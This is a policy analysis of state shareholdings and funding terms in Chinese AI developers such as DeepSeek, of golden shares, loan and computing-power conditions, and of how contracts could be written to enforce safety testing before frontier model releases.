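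The reform's tolerance of losses could reduce officials' opposition to safety delays. An official whose career depends on one developer's results this year has a strong reason to oppose a delay, but that reason would be weaker if evaluators looked at a whole portfolio over many years. The rules also encourage governments to excuse managers for losses if they did their checks properly. If those checks included a frontier developer's safety tests, managers would still be protected when a delay lost money, but not if they had ignored the tests.

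## What state investors hold in Chinese AI developers

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, had no state shareholders until the summer of 2026. State-owned investors now have an interest of about 5 per cent in it, but only one of them, which owns about 0.4 per cent, reportedly has a vote, so the 5 per cent gives the state less control than it seems to. State funds have also bought into several of DeepSeek's rivals, mostly on undisclosed terms.

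### Three years on hedge fund money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as the AI unit of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund reportedly manages more than 70 billion yuan and makes about 5 billion a year in profit, according to 虎嗅's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026), so it could pay for the lab without outside money. DeepSeek still had no outside investors in early 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that caused the share prices of Nvidia and other AI companies to fall sharply.

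Liang started raising money for DeepSeek in April 2026. He used to say that the company was short of advanced chips, not money, but by then it needed both. Larger companies had begun poaching its researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of yuan or more, and DeepSeek had no established share-option scheme to keep them. Its V4 model also required a move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and a single training run cost more than $500 million.

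### A billion yuan with a vote attached

The June round raised more than 50 billion yuan. Liang supplied 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The national AI fund put in 1 billion, about 2 per cent of the total. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, notes that the state's semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, did not lead the round, despite earlier speculation that it would. Some of the Big Fund's money probably reached DeepSeek anyway, since its third phase supplied nearly all of the AI fund's capital.

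The deal gave the other outside investors no control. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) relays an account from two people familiar with the deal, who spoke to The Information, an American technology news site. The investors paid into a limited partnership that Liang manages. The partnership owns the DeepSeek shares, and Liang decides how it votes. The investors get priority access to financial information and later funding rounds, but they can't sell for five years. Only the national AI fund bought its shares directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

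Other reports conflict on how much voting power the fund has. ETO wrote that Liang kept full voting control. DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* says the fund is exempt from the restrictions on other investors, but also says that Liang has 100 per cent of the votes and describes state money as purely financial. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026) likewise says that Liang has every vote, but also that the fund kept its own, which the article links to the state's interest in computing power. It adds that nobody has officially confirmed the terms.

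Company records show that the national AI fund did invest in DeepSeek directly. On 14 July DeepSeek registered the partnership as a shareholder with 8.52 per cent and the fund with 0.28 per cent, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). Under Chinese law, shareholders in a limited company vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles provide otherwise. If DeepSeek's articles follow that rule, the fund had 0.28 per cent of the votes and Liang controlled the other 99.72 per cent, which a reporter could easily round up to 100.

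A vote that small can't block anything unless the company's articles of association also give the fund a veto, which would make its holding a golden share. The 虎嗅 article could be read as describing a special say over computing power, but it cites no document that grants one.

The direct holding may be more useful for the information it gives the fund. Any shareholder in a Chinese limited company has the right to read its board resolutions, the minutes of its shareholders' meetings and its financial reports. The investors in the partnership are not shareholders in DeepSeek, so they lack that right unless they negotiated it. The fund could learn that DeepSeek's board had approved a release despite a bad test result, but only if the decision had gone to the board.

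### The October round

Four months later DeepSeek raised twice as much, and far more of it came from the state. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays the figures, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, and state-owned investors provided 27 per cent of the money. The national AI fund added another 1 billion yuan. China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment bank CICC, the broker CITIC Securities and the insurer China Life each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan.

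DeepSeek doubled its target during the funding round, partly because chips were getting more expensive. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips had gone from about 15 million to 19 million yuan in four months. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

The extra state money seems to have brought no extra control. In November, 31 investors joined a second partnership, which owns 17.27 per cent of DeepSeek. 杨's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), citing company records, reports that this partnership is managed by a company 99 per cent owned by Liang. That company supplied 0.0001 per cent of the partnership's capital, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026).

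The table multiplies each state investor's share of the partnership by 17.27 per cent to estimate its interest in DeepSeek.

| State investor | Share of the partnership | Interest in DeepSeek | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% | Liang's company |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% | Liang's company |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% | Liang's company |
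| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% | Liang's company |
| Two CICC vehicles | 1.91% | 0.33% | Liang's company |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 0.28% | Liang's company |
| National AI fund | Direct holding | About 0.39% | The fund, reportedly |

The last row is partly a guess. The partnership took slightly fewer shares than DeepSeek issued. The remainder is about 0.16 per cent of the company, worth 1 billion yuan at the valuation of 615.5 billion yuan given in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The national AI fund's second payment was the same amount, so the fund probably bought these shares directly again. DeepSeek has not published the details.

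Together these interests come to just under 5 per cent, about the share of OpenAI that Altman discussed giving to the US government. The total leaves out indirect state interests, such as those that several state-owned banks hold through the National Green Development Fund.

If a safety delay cut DeepSeek's value by 2 per cent, the state investors in the table would lose about 600 million yuan in total. China Mobile would lose roughly 160 million of that, but it earns more than 100 billion yuan a year in profit, so the loss gives it little reason to lobby against a delay. It also couldn't vote for a delay under the partnership structure.

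The state investors had little bargaining power because DeepSeek had more offers than it needed. Some investors asked for better terms through their fund managers, and 杨 reports that most were told there was no room to negotiate. They also received little information about the company. DeepSeek screened its investors and turned away at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Some state investors stayed out because their own rules barred this kind of structure. A state investor that had insisted on safety tests would probably have lost its place to a less demanding one.

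Liang still owns about 67.42 per cent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is just above the two-thirds majority Chinese law requires to change a company's articles of association. He also controls the partnerships' votes.

The state may soon have a better opportunity to set conditions. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and plans to start the process before the end of 2026. A listing there requires the exchange's approval and registration with the securities regulator. Officials who decide whether DeepSeek can list have far more leverage over it than a fund with 0.4 per cent of the shares. The prospectus should show whether the fund has any special rights.

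### What the state holds in DeepSeek's rivals

The national AI fund has 60 billion yuan to invest and discloses very little. In October 2026 an industry ministry official said it had backed a number of good projects, but didn't name them. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a compilation from company records and press reports, traced about 16 investments worth roughly 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. They include 8.95 per cent of the security company Chaitin, 3.81 per cent of the robot maker Deep Robotics and 0.80 per cent of iFlytek, which makes speech software and language models. The fund's stake in DeepSeek is the smallest of those whose size is known.

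City governments have been important investors too. The table lists one state investment, or group of investments, for each of five other developers.

| Developer | State investor | Date | Size of stake | Votes or board seat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | National AI fund, as lead investor | By October 2026 | Not given; the round exceeded $3.5 billion | Not given | 战投观察 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | State investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu | March 2025 | Not announced; about 1.8 billion yuan across three deals | Not announced | Company and local announcements |
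| Kling | National AI fund | August 2026 | About 1.14% for 1.4 billion yuan | None mentioned; the fund has redemption rights | Exchange filing, via TechNode |
| 01.AI | Hangzhou and its Linping district | October 2026 | Not given; hundreds of millions of yuan | Not given | Company announcement, via TechNode |
| StepFun | Shanghai's state capital investment company | December 2024 | Not announced; the round raised several hundred million dollars | Not announced | Company announcement |

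Kling's figures are the most reliable because its parent, the video company Kuaishou, is listed in Hong Kong and had to report the deal. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) summarises the filing. The deal values Kling, a video generator, at about 123 billion yuan. The fund's redemption rights would let it demand its money back in certain circumstances, which protects its investment but gives it no say over what Kling releases.

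The national AI fund is most likely to have real influence at Moonshot, where it led a funding round. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms of a round and often gets a board seat, but whether the fund got one at Moonshot isn't public.

Z.ai, which Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019, took money from several cities at once. No city could easily claim to speak for the whole state, and each had its own reasons for wanting the company to grow. If Hangzhou asked for a delay while Chengdu wanted a quick launch, Z.ai's managers would have no clear instruction from their state investors.

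### Golden shares in ByteDance and Alibaba

China's internet regulator, the CAC, has gained more control from some very small stakes. It set up the China Internet Investment Fund with the finance ministry in January 2017. 战投观察 counts 100 companies in the fund's portfolio, at least 36 of them in AI, including the model developers ModelBest and Shengshu. Many of the fund's holdings are ordinary venture investments, but companies linked to it hold China's best-known golden shares.

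In April 2021 one of these companies bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance unit in Beijing that holds licences for the group's Chinese apps, including the short-video service Douyin. The stake came with one of the unit's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official who had worked for the internet regulator. It gave the state no shares in ByteDance's parent company, which owned TikTok.

A similar company took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media unit in Guangzhou in January 2023. The Financial Times reported that the stake was meant to tighten control over content on the video site Youku and the web browser UCWeb. Alibaba's Qwen language models came from its cloud business, so a director of the media unit would have had no obvious say over them.

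The terms of a comparable stake in the social network Weibo are clearer, because Weibo files annual reports with American regulators. According to those reports, the holder of 1 per cent of a Weibo unit can appoint one of the unit's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. The veto is the stronger power, because the other two directors can outvote the one the holder appoints.

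These stakes show that the Chinese state can attach control rights to a holding of just 1 per cent. Similar terms could let it veto the release of a frontier model, but as far as is publicly known, officials have used golden shares to supervise what people read and watch. This supports the view that a state's aims matter more than the size of its stake.

Even on content, the purpose of the stakes is better documented than how the state uses them. Outsiders rarely learn how a government director voted or whether a company dropped a plan because it expected a veto. The regulator behind the fund also licenses and punishes the same companies, so if ByteDance removed a feature after a call from the regulator, outsiders couldn't tell whether the shares had made a difference.

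### Whether the money came early enough to matter

State investment didn't make DeepSeek successful. DeepSeek released R1 about 17 months before the national AI fund invested, and the fund's 1 billion yuan was a small part of a round that investors were competing to join. The October state investment was larger, at roughly 28 billion yuan, but other investors would probably have replaced much of it.

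China Mobile and China Telecom may matter more for the large data centres they run. DeepSeek prefers investors who can help its business, according to 杨. If the two companies supply computing power that DeepSeek couldn't get elsewhere, they could affect its future growth, including by withholding that power. The investment records don't show whether they have agreed to supply any.

Kling also had a successful product and a wealthy parent before the state invested. Moonshot was worth $30 billion by June 2026, according to Jiang, and had many private backers. 01.AI received state money as it was moving away from the frontier. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that 01.AI's public model platform stopped offering trials and programming access in September, a month before the deal. The company now adapts other Chinese developers' open-weight models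 for business customers. Hangzhou is paying for that business and a new headquarters in Linping, so the city's stake gives it little influence over frontier research.

State money could have made more difference at Z.ai and StepFun. Z.ai lost about 3 billion yuan in 2024, according to its listing prospectus, and the United States put it on an export blacklist in January 2025. The 1.8 billion yuan from the March deals would have covered about seven months of losses at the 2024 rate. StepFun was less than two years old when Shanghai invested. But both companies also had private investors, including Tencent, and nobody can know what would have happened without the cities' money.

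State funds sometimes invest early. The China Internet Investment Fund led a 600 million yuan round in the speech-recognition company Unisound in 2018, seven years before it went public. It also backed the robot maker Unitree in 2022, four years before its 2026 listing. These cases suggest that state funds invested late in DeepSeek more because of Liang's independence than because they are generally reluctant to take risks.

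A list of well-known developers also leaves out the ones that failed. Cities backed many companies during the rush to build language models, and a fund that seems to have invested late, judging by DeepSeek, may have invested early in a dozen firms that later closed. State money may therefore have had more influence on how many developers entered the field than on which ones reached the frontier.

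The state gave up bargaining power by investing late. A state fund might have got a veto for much less money in 2024, but it would have had to guess which of more than a hundred developers would become important.

### Whether a stake has changed a safety decision

No published account of these investments describes a state shareholder asking for a dangerous-capability test, delaying a release or stopping a developer from publishing its weights. The golden shares come closest, because Chinese officials often count political content as a safety matter, and by that definition the regulator's fund bought its board seats partly for safety. Those seats have no known connection to decisions about pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control.

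The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Most of the stakes in frontier developers are less than two years old, and DeepSeek's state investors invested within the past six months. Boards meet in private, and an official who wanted a release delayed could call the founder without leaving a record. A company might also drop a risky plan before any shareholder had to object.

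At DeepSeek, though, the ownership structure makes such a case unlikely. The investors with most of the state's money have no votes, and the national AI fund has too few to win a vote. Liang could still agree to a request from the fund because he needs the government's goodwill for his listing and chip supply, but he would have the same reasons if the fund owned no stake.

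## The conditions governments attach to equity, loans and computing power

DeepSeek's state investors got almost nothing but shares. Other governments and funds have bargained harder. Chinese cities want offices and factories in return for investment, and the US government has obtained a veto over the closure of steel plants. The published terms of these deals don't require anyone to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, but most of the full contracts are secret, and some may require it.

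### Money that has to come home

A **reinvestment requirement** obliges a company or fund to bring money or business back to the place that supplied the capital. A city might invest 100 million yuan in an AI developer on condition that the developer spends 150 million there, perhaps on an office or a data centre. Wang links these terms to officials' careers. They change posts every three to five years and want visible results before they move on, so companies often fund short-term projects instead of longer-term ones.

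Beijing has encouraged local governments to drop fixed reinvestment ratios since January 2025, but a city can ask for local benefits in other ways. Pinghu, a small city in Zhejiang province, issued new fund rules in April 2026. Pinghu Municipal Government's *平湖市政府投资基金管理办法* (2026) requires any proposal for the city to invest directly in a company to include a "landing plan" that covers the project's land, investment and output. The city normally can't hold more than 20 per cent of the company or be its largest shareholder. Staff have about a month to check the company, which is very little time to assess a frontier developer's safety testing, but they can draw on the lead investor's checks if a national or provincial fund leads the round.

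Pinghu can withdraw early if, for example, a company hasn't completed the share issue within six months, or misses its investment targets so badly that the city expects a major loss. None of the listed reasons concerns dangerous models. But the last reason on the list lets the city withdraw when a company breaks any requirement the two sides agreed in advance, so officials could add a safety test to a contract without changing the rules. The threat of withdrawal would worry a struggling developer more than a popular one, whose other investors would buy the city's shares.

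Beijing could influence all of these funds at once through the scoring system it introduced in January 2026. The system has 13 indicators, and conformity with national policy makes up 60 per cent of a fund's score, according to 环球网's *四部门重磅发文,政府投资基金力挺新质生产力* (2026). If one indicator measured safety testing, fund managers across the country would have a reason to ask developers about it.

### A listing deadline and an unfinished test

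A **redemption clause** requires a company or its founder to buy back an investor's shares, usually with interest, if the company misses a target. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain one, and that the founder is personally liable about two-thirds of the time. The 80 per cent figure is an estimate by the Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners, according to Slashdot. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* (2026), a guide with a China chapter by the law firm Zhong Lun, puts the share at over 90 per cent.

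A missed deadline for a stock-market listing usually triggers a buyback clause, according to Caixin Global's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). State-backed investors use these clauses too. Shenzhen Capital Group, which has local government backing, has repeatedly sought bids for legal work, mostly on buyback cases. The national AI fund also has redemption rights in the video generator Kling.

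Suppose a developer raised 500 million yuan from a city fund in January 2024. It promised to list its shares by the end of 2027 or return the money with 8 per cent simple interest a year, a total of 660 million yuan. To list on time, it needs revenue from a new model due out in June 2027. In May, its testers find that the model is surprisingly good at breaking into computer networks, and they ask for three more months.

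Those three months would cost the company 40 million yuan in sales, which it can afford. But they would also push the listing into 2028 and let the fund demand its 660 million. The company would get its shares back in exchange, so it might lose little on paper, but it has only 400 million yuan in the bank. The founder guaranteed the payment, so she would owe the other 260 million herself, which gives her a strong personal reason to overrule the testers.

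According to Chambers, founders who can't pay may have their assets seized, face travel restrictions and be placed on a national credit blacklist, and they can't escape the debt through personal bankruptcy. The founder of Neuroo Education, a childcare chain that got into trouble during the pandemic, now owes her investors millions of dollars. She told reporters that they had verbally promised never to enforce their clauses.

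The fund in the example could wait a few months for the listing, but it might worry about losing its redemption right. In December 2025 a Supreme People's Court judge said that if a contract sets no time limit, an investor should generally use a redemption right within six months. The statement isn't binding, and a Beijing court declined to apply the six-month rule in 2025. A cautious fund manager may still demand the money early, or at least make the founder sign a new agreement.

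By Lifeng Partners' count, courts side with investors in over 82 per cent of buyback disputes, but only 4.62 per cent of disputes end in full repayment. One reason, according to ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals*, is that a company has to reduce its registered capital to buy back its own shares, and founders are least willing to cooperate with this when the company is in trouble. Courts have been more willing to uphold clauses that bind the founder personally. The legal pressure therefore falls most heavily on the person who decides when to release the model, and she may lose everything she owns even if the investor recovers only part of the money.

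This pressure has probably grown. Caixin Global's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026) reported that companies trigger the clauses far more often in a weak economy with fewer listings. The pressure doesn't affect every developer. DeepSeek had so many willing investors that it could make most of them accept a five-year lock-up instead.

A contract could remove much of the pressure by extending the listing deadline to cover safety delays. If an outside tester asked for three more months, the company would get three more months to list, and the city fund in the example would earn another 10 million yuan in interest. The tester would have to be independent, because a company running late for ordinary reasons would otherwise be tempted to claim a safety problem.

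### Who picks the borrower

China steers bank loans partly by giving banks lists of companies. In April 2024 the central bank set up a 500 billion yuan programme for technology and equipment upgrades. Ministries draw up the lists, and banks decide for themselves whether to lend, according to Xinhua's *近4000亿元!科技创新和技术改造贷款加速落地* (2024). The central bank recommended nearly 7,000 companies to 21 banks in the first batch, according to Xinhua's *China's central bank reports progress on relending facility for sci-tech innovation* (2024). By mid-November banks had signed contracts with 1,737 companies and projects, so a place on the list evidently didn't guarantee a loan.

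China's central bank encourages lending through relending. When a bank lends 100 million yuan to a company on the list, it can borrow 60 million of that from the central bank. The bank originally paid 1.75 per cent interest on a one-year loan that could be extended twice, according to South China Morning Post's *China pledges US$69 billion in credit backing for tech*. In 2026 the government cut the rate to 1.25 per cent and enlarged the programme to 1.2 trillion yuan, with AI among its 14 sectors, according to Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan*. The bank would now pay 750,000 yuan a year in interest on the 60 million.

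The central bank lends to the bank, not the company, so if the company defaults, the bank normally still has to repay the central bank and takes the loss. The bank therefore has good reason to check whether the company can repay, but little reason to check whether the company's model could help someone make a pathogen.

In early 2025, the state-owned Bank of China released a plan promising the AI industry more than 1 trillion yuan over five years. Its *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance* reports that by the end of June the bank was working with more than 2,300 core companies in the industry and had over 400 billion yuan in outstanding credit. That is about 174 million yuan per company. The bank counts the whole supply chain, however, so many of these companies are probably not model developers. In Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, the bank also offers a special loan for computing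 power.

The bank has adapted its credit checks to technology companies, which often have few buildings or machines to offer as security. It has also looked at ways to avoid blaming loan officers for bad loans if they did their checks properly. In August 2025 it agreed to provide 10 billion yuan to smaller companies that pledge their intellectual property, with an emphasis on AI, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Announces Bank of China to Provide 10 Billion RMB* (2025). If a borrower defaults, the bank can try to sell what the company pledged. Selling most patents would be harmless, but if a developer had pledged the weights of a dangerous model, the loan contract would need to limit who could buy them.

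None of these published terms mentions dangerous capabilities, although individual loan contracts might. Ministries could keep a developer off their lists until it had tested its models, but the subsidies on offer may be too small to influence a frontier developer. For example, a finance ministry notice from 2026 offers smaller private firms, including AI firms, a subsidy of 1.5 percentage points on loans for fixed assets. The subsidy covers up to 50 million yuan of loans per company for up to two years, so a company can get at most 1.5 million yuan, or about $210,000. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its June funding round. A bank that threatened not to renew a billion-yuan loan would have more influence if the developer couldn't borrow elsewhere.

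### What Washington got from Intel and U.S. Steel

The US government has taken stakes in companies since 2025 through the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act for semiconductors and the conversion of government loans into shares, according to American Action Forum. Detailed terms are public for two of the deals.

In August 2025 the US government turned grants it had promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Commerce Department agreed to pay $8.87 billion for up to 433 million shares. The department must vote those shares as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters, such as proposals that would damage Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement.

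Commerce gave up many of its existing conditions in the process. Under the 2024 grant agreement, Intel had to reach project milestones before being paid, share some of its cash flow if projects did unusually well, and follow certain workforce policies. Intel's second *Form 8-K* (2025), signed four days after the first, reports that Commerce had dropped these requirements and paid $5.7 billion at once. Intel still can't spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding in certain countries and doing joint research with certain foreign entities. If it breaks these rules, it may have to repay some or all of the money.

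The government therefore became a large shareholder but lost some of its influence over what Intel built, which shows that a government can weaken its control over a company by buying into it. The milestones had given it a reason to inspect each project and a way to withhold payment, whereas as a shareholder it must vote with the board on most matters. Officials may have thought the milestones were delaying factories they wanted.

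Two other Intel terms are more promising as models for a safety condition. A third party holds 159 million of the shares and releases them to the government as the government makes payments under a separate defence programme. The government also has warrants, which give it the right to buy another 241 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent. At a share price of $30, the government would gain about $2.4 billion at the other shareholders' expense, so those shareholders have good reason to keep the foundry.

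Washington obtained more direct powers over U.S. Steel without investing any money. In June 2025 President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company on condition that the government received a golden share. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, list the decisions that the government can block:

- cutting the investment that Nippon Steel promised, which is $11 billion by 2028
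- changing U.S. Steel's name or headquarters
- moving its legal home out of the United States
- transferring production or jobs abroad
- making significant acquisitions of competing American businesses
- certain decisions about closing or idling existing plants, trade, labour and foreign sourcing

The government also appoints one director, and a committee of three independent directors reports to both the board and the government on whether the company is keeping the agreement. The Sanders bill would not give directors such clear authority to share what they learned.

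The golden share had its first test within three months, when U.S. Steel planned to stop production at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive, told him he wouldn't allow it and said that Trump would use the golden share. The company changed its plans within days. But the concession may have been fairly cheap, because U.S. Steel had already decided to keep paying the workers during the stoppage. Holding back a frontier model for months would cost a developer far more.

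A veto's effect on safety also depends on who holds it. In a November letter to the company, Trump (2025) gave the golden share's veto powers to the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade and appointed a lawyer from the department's investment office as the government's director. If the federal government had a similar share in an AI lab, trade and investment officials might decide whether the lab could release a dangerous model.

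The government can't use the same legal route with most American labs. It could demand the golden share in U.S. Steel because a foreign company was buying the firm, and the law lets the government put national security conditions on foreign takeovers. According to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article, courts have little room to overturn such conditions, and the agreements have to allow effective monitoring. An American lab with no foreign buyer would have to agree to a golden share, or Congress would have to pass a new law. Once a government had the share, though, a veto over releasing models that fail a named test would be no harder to write than a veto over moving the headquarters.

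### Public computing power and a deal in Abu Dhabi

Some governments give developers computing power instead of money. South Korea's science ministry picked five teams in August 2025 to build national AI models with state-funded computing power and data, and planned to reassess them about every six months. In January 2026 it dropped two. One, from the country's largest internet company, Naver, had used a component from a Chinese model, although the ministry wanted teams to build their own.

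South Korea already gives support in stages, with a test at each stage, and its officials are willing to reject a powerful company. It used this process to get capable, home-grown models. The ministry could add a test for dangerous capabilities to the same reviews, if its agreements with the teams don't already require one.

India's government pays up to 40 per cent of the cost of computing time for eligible users. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a large model for Indian languages and promised it the use of about 4,000 Nvidia chips for six months. The government could in principle set new terms each time a developer asked for more computing power. It is unclear whether its agreements include safety tests.

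In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. The companies backed the deal with a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible development. G42 had also reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

The American government had leverage over G42 without investing in it, because G42 needed advanced American chips that nobody could ship to the Emirates without an export licence. The agreement's text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires tests for dangerous capabilities or what happens if G42 breaks it.

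The table compares these arrangements. "None found" refers only to published terms, and the full contracts may contain more.

| Arrangement | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Reporting | Security terms | Veto over release | Repayment on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinghu's fund rules | None found | Fund tracks the investment's progress | None found | None found | City may withdraw early |
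| Typical redemption clause | None found | None found | None found | None found | Yes, with interest, for a missed target |
| Relending and Bank of China loans | None found | Contracts not public | Contracts not public | None found | Contracts not public |
| Intel stake | None found | None found | Limits on foreign research, licensing and expansion | None found | Possible |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None found | Three directors report to the government | US citizens in key posts | Covers plants and jobs, not products | None found |
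| South Korean contest | Unclear | Regular reviews | Unclear | Unclear | Team can lose future support |
| Indian computing programme | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Text not public | Text not public | Yes | Text not public | Text not public |

### Designing a safety condition that works

A workable condition needs a measurable trigger. Anyone can check whether Intel owns 51 per cent of its foundry, but a developer and a government could argue for months about whether a model is "dangerous". A contract could avoid this by requiring a test for any training run above a set amount of computing power, and putting the release on hold if the model scores above a set level. The hold should cover publishing the weights, because the developer can't recall them, and use inside the company, because a very capable model could do damage there before the public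 saw it.

The contract also has to guarantee **access for a tester** whom the developer doesn't choose. The tester would need the model several weeks before release. This should include a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, since people can sometimes undo that training. The tester's fee should be the same whatever the findings. The report should go to the safety regulator as well as the fund, because a fund manager who wants a quick return might prefer to keep a bad result quiet.

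The government should make **payment in stages** because money is hard to get back. Chinese investors usually win their buyback cases and still rarely recover the full sum. Say a developer would gain *G* by skipping a test and releasing early, the government has a chance *p* of catching it, and *W* is the value of the support still to come. If the developer cares only about money, and losing that support is the only penalty, it will take the test when

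p × W > G

Suppose a government provides $600 million of computing power in eight quarterly instalments of $75 million, on condition that the developer does a safety test before releasing a model. Skipping the test to release early is worth $200 million to the developer, but the government has an 80 per cent chance of catching it and would then withhold the remaining instalments. With four instalments left, the developer would expect to lose $240 million (80 per cent of $300 million), so it does the test. With three left, it would expect to lose only $180 million, so the condition no longer deters it from skipping the test in the last nine months of support.

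The government could fix this by withholding a final payment of more than $250 million until the developer had finished its tests. It could also take warrants like those in the Intel deal, which it could exercise if the developer released an untested model. Warrants would last beyond the final payment, but they would become worthless if the model caused a disaster and the share price collapsed.

Officials might also pay the developer after a failed test because they want the project to succeed. The contract could reduce this risk by having a third party hold the money and release it only when the tester confirms that the developer has met the condition. A minister who wanted to waive the condition would then have to do so in writing, and ideally in public.

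The example assumes that the developer can't get the same computing power elsewhere. If it could buy that computing power at the market price, it would lose only the government's discount by breaking the condition. But advanced chips can be harder to replace than money. DeepSeek could turn investors away but was short of chips, so a government could probably have demanded more from it in return for computing power than in return for investment.

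## Whether governments enforce safety rules on firms they own

A safety condition only works if someone enforces it, and critics of state ownership expect governments to enforce rules less strictly on companies they partly own. No AI case tests this yet, because state stakes in frontier developers are so new. The much longer records of waterworks, reactors and mines suggest that regulators are somewhat more lenient with public bodies, and may be much more lenient with politically connected companies. China's coal mines seem to contradict this, but their size may explain why.

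### Water utilities that skip their tests

The most direct evidence comes from American environmental law, which applies to public and private facilities alike. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do similar work. They followed 4,111 power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011, 532 of them government-owned, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, nearly nine in ten of them government-owned. The comparisons adjust for differences such as state, year, past violations and local poverty.

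| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules | About 9% more likely | Unlikely |
| Serious breach of clean air rules | About 20% more likely | Unlikely |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Unlikely |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Unlikely |
| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | Yes |
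| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Unlikely |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | Yes |

The gaps are small in absolute terms. A public power plant or hospital was about 1 percentage point more likely than a private one to be in breach in a given year, and a public water utility committed roughly one extra monitoring violation every five or six years.

The monitoring violations are the most relevant to AI, since most safety requirements for AI developers would also be duties to test and report. A utility commits a monitoring violation when its staff take too few water samples, analyse them badly or report the results late. A missed test is usually the management's fault, whereas a health violation may happen because the local river is dirty.

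Konisky and Teodoro suggest several reasons for the gap. A public manager who needs new equipment has to persuade politicians to raise the money, while a private firm can more easily pass the cost on to customers. A fine on a city waterworks also falls on the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can't close the only water supplier in town. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative cases over the Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the environmental rules.

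An AI developer with private shareholders can raise money without asking politicians, so it wouldn't have the public manager's budget problem, but it might still have the political allies. The study can't show how much each reason contributes. It also covers facilities that governments mostly own outright, so it is weak evidence about a 5 per cent stake.

The result also depends on which facilities are compared. When Konisky and Teodoro included facilities from every industry in the federal air pollution records, the gap in compliance became small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study of water systems concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's own figures show several differences. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against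 drawing simplistic conclusions.

A government may find it easier to be strict with private companies because voters blame the companies for the cost. Teodoro, Zhang and Switzer argue in *Private Implementation of Public Policy* that private provision lets governments separate a policy from its political consequences in this way. But private ownership doesn't keep politics out. In *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?*, Boylan studied American electric utilities from 1964 to 2014 and found more political distortion in the prices of for-profit utilities than in those of government-owned ones. His study is about prices, though, and a politician may meddle in electricity bills without interfering in safety inspections.

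### Reactors under new owners

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that the reactors became safer and produced more electricity after the sales.

Hausman compared how safety changed at reactors that were sold with how it changed at those that weren't. For example, if incidents fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be two fewer incidents a year. This method excludes industry-wide improvements, but it assumes that safety would have changed equally in both groups without the sales.

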